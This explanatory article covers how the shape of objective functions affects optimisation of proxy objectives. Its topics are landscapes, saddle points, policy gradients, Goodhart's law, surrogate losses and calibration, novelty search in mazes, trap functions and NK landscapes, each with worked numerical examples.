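# How the shape of an objective function affects the optimisation of proxy objectives

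## Objectives, proxies and landscapes

In optimisation and machine learning, an objective function gives every candidate solution a score, and a training process searches for candidates that score well. A candidate may be a string of bits, a delivery route, or the billions of numbers inside a language model (its parameters). Designers call the score a reward when higher is better and a loss when lower is better. Flipping the sign of a loss turns it into a reward, so designers can use either one.

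Designers often train a system on a proxy objective, which stands in for the intended objective they care about, and hope that raising the proxy also raises the intended objective. The intended objective may be impossible to compute, for example because people cannot judge every answer a chatbot might give. It may also be computable but useless as a guide, because it has the same value for nearly all the candidates that training tries. How well a proxy works depends partly on the shapes of the two functions, including where they slope, where they are flat and where they peak.

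### Landscapes and local search

The usual picture of an objective function's shape goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1932 described evolution as movement over a surface whose height is reproductive success. In *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025) define a landscape as a set of candidates, a function that scores them, and a neighbourhood, which is a rule for deciding which candidates are close to each other. For strings of bits, a common rule is that two strings are neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. A 20-bit string then has 20 neighbours, out of about a million possible strings.

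The simplest search on such a landscape is hill climbing. In the version described in *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012), the algorithm starts at some candidate, moves to its best neighbour if that neighbour scores higher, and repeats until no neighbour does. A local optimum is a candidate that scores higher than all its neighbours but is not the best overall. The basin of an optimum is the set of starting points from which a given local search ends there. *Nearest-Better Network for Visualizing and Analyzing Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) states this definition formally.

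*NILS* (2012), a paper on factory scheduling, defines a plateau as a set of neighbouring candidates with equal scores. Some authors, including Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel, call a candidate a local optimum if no neighbour scores better, which makes every point in the middle of a plateau a local optimum. Distinguishing plateaus from peaks is useful because a search can sometimes leave a plateau by moving between candidates with equal scores, but to leave a peak it has to accept a worse score or take a longer step.

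### Eleven points in a row

Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and consecutive numbers are neighbours. The intended objective is 0 at every number up to 7, then 1 at 8, 2 at 9 and 3 at 10. A hill climber that starts at 2 never moves, because 1 and 3 also score 0. It reaches 10 only if it starts at 7 or above.

If the climber is given the proxy x, every step to the right is an improvement, so it walks to 10. If the proxy equals x everywhere except at 5, where it drops to 3, there is a minor peak at 4 and the climber stops there. If the proxy is 10 − x, the climber walks left and ends at 0.

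| Objective that the climber follows | End point | Proxy at the end | Intended objective at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended objective | 2 (never moves) | none | 0 |
| x | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| x with a minor peak at 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 − x | 0 | 10 | 0 |

How easily the climber can raise the proxy is one question. Whether the intended objective rises with it is another, and the answers can come in any combination. Both x and 10 − x are easy: the climber takes each to its maximum of 10, and anyone who watched only the proxy would see a perfect score in both runs. Yet 10 − x ends at the worst place on the line, the point farthest from the rise. The climber loses nothing on the way there from 2, because the plateau is level, but a climber that started at 9 would fall from 2 to 0 on the intended objective. The proxy with the minor peak has its highest point in the right place, at 10, and the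 climber cannot reach it from 2. (An objective can also be deceptive, which is to say that local improvements lead away from its own best solution.)

The landscape also depends on the search method. If the climber can look two points to either side, the minor peak disappears, because 6 scores higher than 4 and the climber jumps over the dip and carries on to 10. The wider neighbourhood doesn't help with the intended objective, whose plateau is too broad, and with 10 − x it only gets the climber to 0 in one step. Jones (1995), writing about evolutionary algorithms, called this a "one-operator, one-landscape" view, where an operator is a way of producing new candidates from old ones. He also separated the structure of a landscape from the way a search navigates it. For instance, a climber that accepts equal scores would drift at random across the plateau of the intended objective until it reached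 8, and would then climb to 10. This change leaves the points, neighbours and scores as they were, but extends the basin of 10 to the whole line.

### Slopes, saddles and curvature

A neural network's parameters are real numbers, so its landscape is usually a continuous surface and training can use its slope. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Gradient ascent changes each parameter by a small amount in proportion to its slope, and gradient descent makes the opposite change to reduce a loss. Both stop at a critical point, where all the slopes are zero.

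The type of critical point depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. With many parameters, the curvature is a matrix, the Hessian, and each of its eigenvalues gives the curvature along one direction. If all the eigenvalues are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and some negative, the point is a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

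*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses the loss 5x² − y² as an illustration, which has a saddle at x = y = 0. If gradient descent starts at x = 1 and y = 0.001 with a step size of 0.05, each step halves x and increases y by 10%. After ten steps, x and the loss are both very close to 0, but y needs more than sixty further steps to reach 1. For most of those steps the loss curve is almost flat, and descent seems to have reached a local minimum.

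Dauphin and colleagues argued that saddles of this sort, rather than bad local minima, are the main obstacle in large problems. Their theoretical evidence came from random functions, where a critical point with a loss well above the global minimum is almost certainly a saddle, because the chance that every direction curves upward shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They then located critical points of a small network's loss on shrunken images and found that, as in random functions, points with higher loss had a larger share of directions that curve downward.

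That is weak evidence about networks in general, and later work has complicated it. Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, showed that even linear networks can have many bad local minima under some smooth convex losses. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) studies the plateaus of critical points created by splitting a neuron to widen a network. If the narrow network was at a well-behaved local minimum, the plateau contains either both minima and saddles or only saddles. If the narrow network was at a saddle, every point on the plateau is a saddle.

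A flat training curve does not show that training is over. Networks that start from very small parameters often move from one saddle point to another, and their loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, as *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes. There is still no proof of this behaviour that covers the whole of training in deeper networks.

### Policies and expected return

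In reinforcement learning the candidate is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The environment hands out rewards along the way, and the return of one run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones discounted. The objective J(θ) is the expected return: the average over all the runs that a policy with parameters θ might produce. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives its gradient, the policy gradient:

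$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(\sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\right) R(\tau)\right]$$

Here τ is one run, R(τ) is its return, and π_θ is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s at step k. The sum in the brackets is the direction to move the parameters to make that run more likely, and the return is the weight on that direction. So the algorithm samples some runs and shifts the parameters to make those with higher returns more likely. Implementations usually subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from R(τ) to reduce noise without changing the expected gradient.

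The derivation uses the fact that the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. This turns the slope of the average reward into an average that can be estimated by sampling. The method does not need the slope of the reward itself, so the reward can be as simple as a 0 or 1.

Averaging also changes the landscape. On the eleven points, a policy that picks every point with equal probability has an expected intended score of 6/11, and moving a little probability from 2 to 10 raises it at once. The plateau that trapped the hill climber is gone. But a policy that nearly always picks 2 will almost never sample 8, 9 or 10, and if every sampled run has a return of zero, so does the estimated gradient. (For softmax policies, the kind that language models use, even the exact gradient can nearly vanish.)

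### Parameters, behaviours and the word "flat"

Training changes a network's parameters, but designers care about its behaviour, and the loss has a different landscape over each. Trager and colleagues describe the loss in two steps, in which the parameters determine a function and the function determines the loss. They call a critical point in parameter space pure if its function is also a critical point of the loss among the functions the network can represent, and spurious if it exists only because of how the parameters encode the function.

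A model with two parameters shows how the slope of the loss can differ between behaviours and parameters. The model multiplies its input by ab, and its loss is (ab − 1)². As a function of the product c = ab, the loss has a slope of −2 at c = 0, so gradient descent on c would move away from always outputting zero. At a = b = 0, however, the slopes for a and b are both zero, and gradient descent on a and b never leaves that point. At a = 0 and b = 1 the model also always outputs zero, but the slope for a is −2, so gradient descent does leave.

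Equal distances between parameters also do not imply equal distances between distributions. In Murphy's example, two bell curves whose means lie a fixed distance apart are nearly the same distribution if both are wide, but barely overlap if both are narrow.

The literature uses the word "flat" for three separate properties. One is a lack of slope at the starting point, which leaves training with no direction to follow, as at point 2 on the line. Another is low curvature at an optimum, which means the objective changes only slowly around it. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) collects the usual ways of measuring this kind of flatness. Some researchers use the volume of the connected region where the loss stays within a fixed margin of the minimum, others use the eigenvalues of the Hessian, and others use the highest loss within a small ball around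 the minimum.

The remaining property is that the parameters may be able to move in some direction without changing behaviour. In the toy model, a can grow from 1 to 10 while b shrinks from 1 to 0.1, with their product staying at 1 throughout. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries in real architectures. In a network of rectified units (which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise), one can scale up a neuron's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights by the same factor. In the attention layers of a language model, two of the weight matrices can be changed together in many ways that cancel out. Swapping two neurons also preserves the function, but it is a jump between distant points rather than movement in a direction.

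Flatness at the starting point stalls training, while flatness around the optimum makes errors in the parameters less harmful. A symmetry by itself has neither effect, but it can make measurements of curvature misleading. For example, the function (ab − 1)² is at its minimum everywhere on the curve ab = 1, where one eigenvalue of the Hessian is 0 and the other is 2(a² + b²). The second eigenvalue is 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, a fifty-fold difference even though the product ab is the same. Dinh and colleagues proved the corresponding result for networks with one layer of rectified units. Rescaling the weights can make the sharpest curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing the network's outputs. If flatness is instead measured by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, every minimum with non-zero weights is infinitely flat.

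A popular hypothesis holds that flat minima generalise better to new data. Researchers have continued to find this correlation despite earlier work challenging the hypothesis, but *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which models generalise perfectly whether their minima are sharp or flat. Curvature also depends on how a model is parameterised, so a curvature figure means little without that information.

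### Goodhart's law

A proxy may also begin as a good guide and then stop being one. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern found in statistics is likely to break down once somebody leans on it "for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as such a collapse in the relationship between a goal and its proxy, with optimisation as the cause. They distinguish four variants:

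- Regressional: selection for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
- Extremal: optimisation pushes the system into extreme states, where a relationship that held in ordinary ones no longer does.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher changes the grades and nobody learns more.
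- Adversarial: other agents with goals of their own exploit the measure, as in the story of a bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

Some Goodhart effects are worse than others. In the simplest regressional model, the proxy is the goal plus independent noise. If the goal and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, a candidate with a proxy score of 4 has an expected goal score of 2, and one with a proxy score of 6 has an expected goal score of 3. The expected goal score still rises, but half as fast as the proxy score. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) uses "strong" only for cases in which the expected goal score falls as the threshold on the proxy rises. Many writers on AI use "Goodhart effect" only for such a fall, and "reward hacking" for cases in which a system scores highly through behaviour that does not serve the intended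 objective.

Both papers model optimisation, at least initially, as selecting all states whose proxy score exceeds some threshold. This selection ignores which states are neighbours, so it can reach every high-scoring state. A local search can reach only the states it can get to through a series of uphill steps. Suppose the proxy 10 − x has a dip at 7, where it scores 1 instead of 3. A climber that starts at 9 now stops at 8, and the intended objective falls from 2 to 1 instead of to 0. This dip keeps the climber from a worse end point, unlike the dip at 5, which kept a climber from a good one.

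## Training classifiers on a smooth stand-in for the error count

In classification, designers can write down both the intended objective and its proxy, and theorists have proved how the two are related. A classifier assigns inputs to classes. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a linear classifier with parameters w and b computes a score f(x) = w·x + b from an input's features x and predicts the sign of that score. The boundary between the classes is a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions, and theorists call the classifier a halfspace. The intended objective is to minimise the share of examples the classifier gets wrong. This share is called the zero–one loss because each example counts as 0 if it is classified correctly and 1 if not.

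### Why the error count gives no direction

A small change in the weights moves the boundary slightly. Unless the boundary crosses an example, every prediction stays the same and so does the number of errors. The error count is therefore constant across whole regions of weight space and jumps at the borders between them. As He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, point out, its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent never takes a step. (Reinforcement learning has a similar plateau when every attempt at a mathematics problem scores zero.)

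The number of regions is finite, because a flat boundary can split a finite set of examples in only so many ways. For 100 points in a plane, no three of them on a line, Cover's 1965 formula gives 9,902 ways. Xi He and Max Little built an algorithm that always finds a boundary with the fewest errors, in time that grows roughly as N^(D+1) for N examples with D features. The algorithm is practical with two or three features. With 20 features, 100 examples can have more than 10^21 splits.

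If some linear classifier makes no errors at all, linear programming finds one efficiently. Otherwise, finding the one with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Even a very poor approximation can be hard to find. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a linear classifier with just 51% accuracy is NP-hard, even when an AND of several yes-or-no features gives the right label for, say, 99% of examples. Such an AND is itself a linear classifier, so one with 99% accuracy exists.

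The result covers only algorithms that must return a halfspace. For algorithms that may return any kind of classifier, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that no NP-hardness results are known, and the existing hardness results rest on further assumptions. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, showed that learning is hard for these algorithms too, assuming that certain problems about grids of points are hard in the worst case.

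Assumptions about the inputs help somewhat. If the d features follow a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, known algorithms get within α of the lowest error rate in time that grows as d to a power of order 1/α², and Tiegel proved a nearly matching lower bound. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this hardness result to boundaries through the origin, under a cryptographic assumption. The problem is much easier if the goal is only to get within a fixed multiple of the lowest error, plus α. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) achieves this in polynomial time for Gaussian inputs, while also limiting how much any one training example can affect the result.

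### The hinge and logistic losses

Designers replace the error count with a surrogate loss. Most surrogates depend on the margin, m = y·f(x), where y is the correct label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the classifier's score. The margin is positive if the prediction is right, and its size is the score's distance from zero. The zero–one loss is 1 for m ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − m). The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)).

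| Margin | Zero–one loss | Hinge | Logistic | Logistic divided by ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 2.13 | 3.07 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The hinge loss is never below the zero–one loss, so the average hinge loss is an upper bound on the error rate. The logistic loss is too low at margin 0 to give such a bound, but dividing it by ln 2 fixes this without moving its minimum.

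Unlike the error count, both losses slope downwards wherever an example is misclassified. At margins of −2, 0 and 2, the slope of the logistic loss is about −0.88, −0.5 and −0.12, so even a correctly classified example has a small effect on the weights. Both losses are also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. For a linear classifier, the total loss is then convex in the weights, so any local minimum is also global. Gradient descent with suitable step sizes can approach the lowest value from any starting point.

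### Classification calibration

An easy descent is only useful if the bottom of the surrogate is also a good place for the error rate. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out when this holds. The same input can occur with different labels, so let η be the probability that its label is +1. If a classifier gives the input a score of α, its expected loss there under a surrogate φ is

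$$C_\eta(\alpha) = \eta\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-\eta)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

The best prediction is +1 if η is above 1/2 and −1 if it is below. The surrogate is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 1/2, the lowest expected loss is strictly higher when the score must be zero or have the wrong sign. For the hinge loss with η = 0.7, the expected loss is 1 − 0.4α for a score α between −1 and 1. The minimum is 0.6, at α = 1, while the lowest expected loss for a score at or below zero is 1.

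A convex surrogate φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and has a negative slope there. These conditions are sufficient because the slope of the expected loss at a score of α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0). If η is above 1/2, that slope is negative, so some small positive score does better than a score of zero, and by convexity no negative score does. If η is below 1/2, the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

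The argument can fail if the loss has a kink at zero. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a loss equal to e^(−2m) for m ≤ 0 and e^(−m) for m > 0. With η = 0.4, the correct prediction is −1, but the expected loss is lowest at a score of exactly zero.

Their main theorem covers classifiers that are still short of the optimum. Let R(f) be the error rate of a classifier f and R* the lowest error rate of any classifier, and define R_φ(f) and R_φ* in the same way for the surrogate. Then

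$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f)-R_\varphi^*,$$

where ψ is a function that can be worked out from φ. For a calibrated loss, driving the excess surrogate loss on the right to zero also drives the excess error to zero. For the hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ, and for the squared hinge loss ψ(θ) = θ². If training brings the surrogate to within 0.01 of its lowest possible value, the error rate is within 0.01 of its own minimum in the first case, but the theorem guarantees only 0.1 in the second.

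The logistic loss also has a square-root guarantee, which creates a trade-off between how quickly the proxy can be optimised and how tightly it bounds the classification error. According to *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026), the optimisation error after T steps can shrink as 1/T for smooth losses such as the logistic, compared with 1/√T for the hinge, which has a kink at margin 1. Mohri and Zhong constructed losses that are straight lines between margins −1 and 1 and curve smoothly at one or both ends. These losses combine the faster optimisation of smooth losses with the hinge's linear guarantee.

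Convexity makes optimisation easy, but calibration doesn't require it. The S-shaped loss 1 − tanh(km), with k > 0, is calibrated and has the same linear guarantee as the hinge loss, but its training objective can have local minima.

### One distant outlier

The theorem compares a classifier with the best measurable function, which can give every input its own score. A linear classifier's scores must be a linear function of the input, and under that restriction even a calibrated surrogate can favour a classifier that makes more errors.

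Suppose there is one feature, x, and nine examples. Four have x = 1 and label +1, four have x = −1 and label −1, and the last is an outlier with x = −10 and label +1. The classifier with w = 1 and b = 0 misclassifies only the outlier. The other eight examples have a margin of 1 and a hinge loss of zero, but the outlier has a margin of −10 and a loss of 11. The classifier with w = 0 and b = 1 predicts +1 for every example. It misclassifies four examples, each with a loss of 2, for a total of 8. Every other choice of w and b gives a total above 8.

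The hinge loss is therefore lower for the classifier that makes four errors than for the one that makes one. As the weights move in a straight line from the first classifier to the second, the hinge loss falls steadily from 11 to 8, while the number of errors jumps from one to five and then drops to four when the outlier's score becomes positive. The logistic loss has the same problem on this data. The classifier that minimises it, near w = −0.02 and b = 0.20, also labels every point +1.

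Descent reaches the global minimum of the proxy here, so the problem isn't caused by a local optimum or plateau. It arises because a misclassified example adds 1 to the error count however far it is from the boundary, while its hinge loss grows with that distance. If the outlier were at −5, the first classifier would have a total hinge loss of 6 and would be the hinge optimum.

A richer class of classifiers also solves the problem. If the score can take any value at each x, it can be 1 at x = 1, −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = −10, which gives zero hinge loss and zero errors. Mohri and Zhong use bounds that apply to restricted classes, but these include a term called the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest average loss that one member of the class can achieve and the average loss if each input could have its own best member. On the nine examples, the gap for the hinge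 loss is 8/9, and the corresponding bound shows only that the hinge optimum has an error rate of at most 8/9, when its actual error rate is 4/9.

### Worst cases and label noise

The damage can be much greater than in this example. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that for any convex loss and any small error rate ν, there is a dataset on which the best linear classifier has error ν but the one that minimises the surrogate has error close to 1. Most examples in the dataset lie very close to zero and have labels that match their sign, while a few at −1 and +1 have the opposite labels.

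They also found that surrogates do better under a margin condition. Suppose the inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin and some classifier with weights of length at most B has a margin of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the examples. Then the hinge optimum has an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν, and no convex loss can improve on this worst-case guarantee by more than a factor of about two. With B = 9 and ν = 0.01, the bound is 10%. The worst case grows with the square of B for the squared hinge loss and exponentially with B for the exponential loss, e^(−m). In the outlier example, dividing x by 10 to meet the distance condition gives B = 10 and ν = 1/9, so the bound is above 1 and doesn't limit the error rate.

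Random errors in the labels can also make the minimiser of a smooth loss classify badly. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simpler ones. Their data set has one example at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), for a small positive γ. All four have the label +1, so the sign of the first feature classifies them perfectly. Long and Servedio then flipped each label with some fixed probability below one half. For any such probability and any loss in a broad class that includes the logistic and exponential losses, there is a γ for which the classifier that minimises the loss on the noisy data gets two of the four clean examples wrong.

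A large weight on the first feature gives a high loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0), so training keeps that weight small. The example at (γ, 5γ) then tilts the boundary so far that both examples at (γ, −γ) are misclassified. Stopping training early does not prevent this, and limiting the size of the weights also fails on a similarly constructed dataset.

Many later papers attributed the failure to convex losses or boosting, but *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) attributes it to the restriction to linear classifiers. The paper introduces a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of classifier with the same losses. On this data, the algorithm fails in the same way with linear classifiers but learns the best possible predictor with decision trees, whatever the noise rate. This fits Long and Servedio's explanation of why their result does not contradict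 the consistency theorems. A linear classifier must make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses, while an unrestricted one can keep its scores low everywhere so that no error has a large loss.

Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, where m is the margin, in 2015. They proved that random label noise does not change its minimiser among linear classifiers with weights of limited length. However, Long and Servedio found data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly but on which this minimiser is wrong half the time, even without noise (*The perils of being unhinged*, 2021). A given increase in margin lowers the unhinged loss equally whether or not the example is already classified correctly, so minimising the loss can leave some examples misclassified in order to increase margins that are already positive.

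A non-convex loss can do better than a convex one in some settings. In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise*, Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) replaced the step in the error count with the smooth curve 1/(1 + e^(m/σ)) and kept the weights at length one. The loss on an outlier is then never more than 1. For boundaries through the origin and certain input distributions, including Gaussians, they proved that gradient descent on random samples gets within a constant factor of the lowest error, plus a small tolerance. The width σ can't be too small, because examples near the boundary would then have most of the influence, and those may all be mislabelled. They also found one pattern of noise, with labels flipped far from the origin, that prevents every convex loss from achieving a constant factor. The shortfall is mild for Gaussian inputs, since the factor grows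 only as the square root of the logarithm of one over the lowest error.

Improving the labels may be easier. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) showed that combining several labels for each example, such as by majority vote, can restore consistency even for some restricted classes of classifier. A vote among enough independent labels would usually correct Long and Servedio's random flips, but it would not help with the outlier at −10 if +1 is its true label.

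Surrogates tend to lose less accuracy on real data than in these constructions. He and Little compared their exact algorithm with standard methods on six small data sets. On the training data, logistic regression was 0.4 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the exact algorithm, and support vector machines were 0.4 to 5 points less accurate. The exact algorithm was also more accurate on held-out examples in most of the data sets, so its advantage was not just overfitting.

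Despite these limits, minimising a calibrated surrogate loss over a rich enough class of classifiers provably minimises the intended objective too, a guarantee most proxies lack. The proof is possible because the error count has a known formula and depends on the same margin as the surrogate. Designers can also count errors on fresh labelled examples after training to discover a failure like the one with the outlier. Neither the proof nor this check is possible when nobody can compute the intended objective.

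## A maze in which getting closer to the goal leads to a dead end

It is easy to check whether a robot has reached the goal of a maze, but until one does, every robot scores zero and the search has no basis for selecting among them. The intended objective is then a plateau, and the natural proxy is how close each robot gets to the goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, built a maze on which selecting for this proxy did no better than selecting robots at random, while a search that ignored the goal nearly always succeeded.

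### The robot and the maps

The simulated robot had six rangefinders, which measured the distance to the nearest obstacle, and four sensors that indicated the direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into steering and speed. The candidates in the search were these networks, so a solution was a controller that could drive the robot through the maze, which is harder to find than a route on a map.

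Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with an algorithm called NEAT. It starts with a population of very simple networks (here 250), lets the higher-scoring ones reproduce, and randomly changes their offspring, sometimes adding a connection or neuron. The proxy score was b − d, where d is the straight-line distance from the robot to the goal at the end of its run and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. A robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the goal, and a search could test up to 250,000 networks.

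Both maps have dead ends near the goal. On the medium map, a robot can score higher than one stuck in a dead end by weaving part of the way along the correct route. On the hard map, the search has to pass through robots with much lower scores before it finds one that reaches the goal. The table shows how many searches solved each map, including a version of the hard map with two walls removed.

| Basis of selection | Medium map | Hard map | Hard map, two walls removed |
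|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tested |

The intended objective has a plateau, which gives no basis for selection, so random selection shows roughly what that objective would achieve by itself. Compared with random selection, closeness was a useful proxy on the medium map but useless on the hard map. (A later passage in the paper gives closeness four successes on the hard map instead of three, which doesn't change the conclusion.) Even on the medium map, closeness took about 56,000 evaluations on average to find a solution, compared with about 18,000 for novelty.

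### Selecting for novelty

Novelty search keeps NEAT as it is and replaces the score. For each new network, it works as follows:

1. Run the robot and record where it ends up. This position is the network's "behaviour".
2. Measure the squared distance from this position to the end positions of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots.
3. Average the k smallest of these distances, with k = 15. The result is the network's novelty, and NEAT uses it in place of closeness.
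4. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the position to the archive permanently.
5. Check whether the robot reached the goal, and stop the search if it did.

In symbols, the novelty of a behaviour x is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

where μ_i is its i-th nearest neighbour. If fifteen earlier robots stopped at the same spot in a dead end, another robot that stops there has a novelty of zero. One that stops 10 units away from its fifteen nearest neighbours has a novelty of 100. The landscape therefore changes during the search, because places lose their value as robots fill them.

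### Why closeness fails on the hard map

The closeness proxy has its global optimum in the right place, because no robot can score higher than one that stops at the goal. But suppose the dead end is 20 units from the goal and the correct route passes through a point 60 units away. With b = 100, a robot in the dead end scores 80 and one that has followed the correct route to that point scores 40. The second robot's network may need only a few more changes to solve the maze, but it has few offspring because its score is low. Lehman and Stanley call such intermediate solutions stepping stones. A designer who knew the route could reward progress along it, but on a more ambitious problem the stepping stones may be unknown.

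In the maze, the proxy's global optimum is good, but the search doesn't reach it. The outlier in the classification example caused the opposite problem, because descent reached the proxy's global optimum and that optimum was a bad classifier. The maze also has no Goodhart effect in the sense of the intended objective falling as the proxy rises, since the intended objective is zero at the start and still zero when the robots settle in the dead end.

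Novelty is also a proxy, and it depends on how the designer defines behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tested several definitions on the hard map. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a run, instead of once at the end, made no significant difference. Treating all end positions in the same square of a four-by-four grid as identical increased the search from 35,000 evaluations to about 117,000. When they defined behaviour as the robot's closeness to the goal, only 11 of 40 searches succeeded. A robot in the dead end and one far along a different path can be equally close to the goal, so this version treats them as the same and may discard a stepping stone. The designer therefore has to know which differences between robots matter, even without knowing the route.

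### Deception and trap functions

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve it in a reasonable time. David Goldberg's original 1987 definition was narrower. He considered short patterns of bits, known as building blocks, and called a problem deceptive if combining the blocks that look best does not lead to the global optimum.

The standard example is the trap function, which David Ackley introduced in 1987 and which Goldberg later analysed with Kalyanmoy Deb. Poli and Galván-López (2007), in *On the effects of bit-wise neutrality on fitness distance correlation*, define it for strings of ℓ bits, where u is the number of ones:

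$$f(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a}{u_{\min}}\,(u_{\min}-u) & \text{if } u \le u_{\min} \\[2ex] \dfrac{b}{\ell-u_{\min}}\,(u-u_{\min}) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The score falls from a to zero as u grows to u_min and then rises to b when every bit is one. With ℓ = 5, a = 4, b = 5 and u_min = 4, the 32 strings have these scores:

| Number of ones | Number of strings | Score | Where the hill climber ends |
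|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 00000 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 00000 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 00000 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 00000 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 11111 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 11111 |

A hill climber that always moves to its best neighbour reaches 11111 only if it starts there or one bit away, so 26 of the 32 starting points lead to the lower peak. From 10110, for example, it raises its score from 1 to 4 by removing a one at each step. A climber that picks at random among the improving neighbours does worse. From a string with four ones, only one of its five possible moves leads to 11111, so its chance of getting there from a random start is 1 in 16.

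The trap also meets Goldberg's definition. Strings that start with 0 have an average score of 2, while those that start with 1 average 1.375, and the same holds for each of the other positions. Setting any two, three or four positions to zero also gives a higher average than any other setting of those positions. An algorithm that judges parts of a solution by their average score would therefore choose a zero everywhere. Placing twenty of these traps side by side and adding their scores produces a landscape with more than a million peaks, and the best-neighbour climber reaches the highest one from about three in every 10^15 starting points.

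Researchers disagree about how much deception contributes to the difficulty of real problems. According to Lehman and Stanley, Whitley argued in 1991 that only problems with some deception are challenging, while others thought its importance was overstated. *What Makes a Problem Hard for a Genetic Algorithm?* identifies several independent causes of failure and warns against a theory that focuses on only one.

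### The NK model and ruggedness

Having many peaks can also make a landscape difficult to optimise. In the biologist Stuart Kauffman's NK model, the number of peaks can be adjusted. A candidate is a string of N bits, and each bit's contribution to the score is a random amount that depends on its own value and the values of K other bits. If K is 0, each bit can be set to its better value independently, so the landscape has a single peak.

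Interactions between bits create more local optima. Suppose a pair of bits scores 3 for 00, 4 for 11, and 1 for 01 or 10. Then 00 is a local optimum, because reaching 11 takes two flips and the first lowers the score. When K is at its maximum of N − 1, each bit's contribution depends on every other bit, so flipping any bit changes every contribution and neighbouring strings have unrelated scores. Each string then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of scoring higher than all N of its neighbours, which would make it a local optimum. With 20 bits, there are about 50,000 local optima on average.

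Some peaks are easier to find than others. *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) describes how the optima of NK landscapes tend to cluster in a "central massif". *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) found that taller peaks had wider basins, which favours good solutions, but that the basin of the global optimum still became harder to reach as K grew.

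Counting peaks requires checking every string, so researchers often estimate ruggedness by sampling. The autocorrelation method, which Edward Weinberger described in 1990, uses a random walk that flips one random bit at each step. The correlation between the scores at consecutive steps is close to 1 on a smooth landscape and close to 0 on a rugged one. In the NK model, this correlation falls as K increases because each flip changes more of the contributions.

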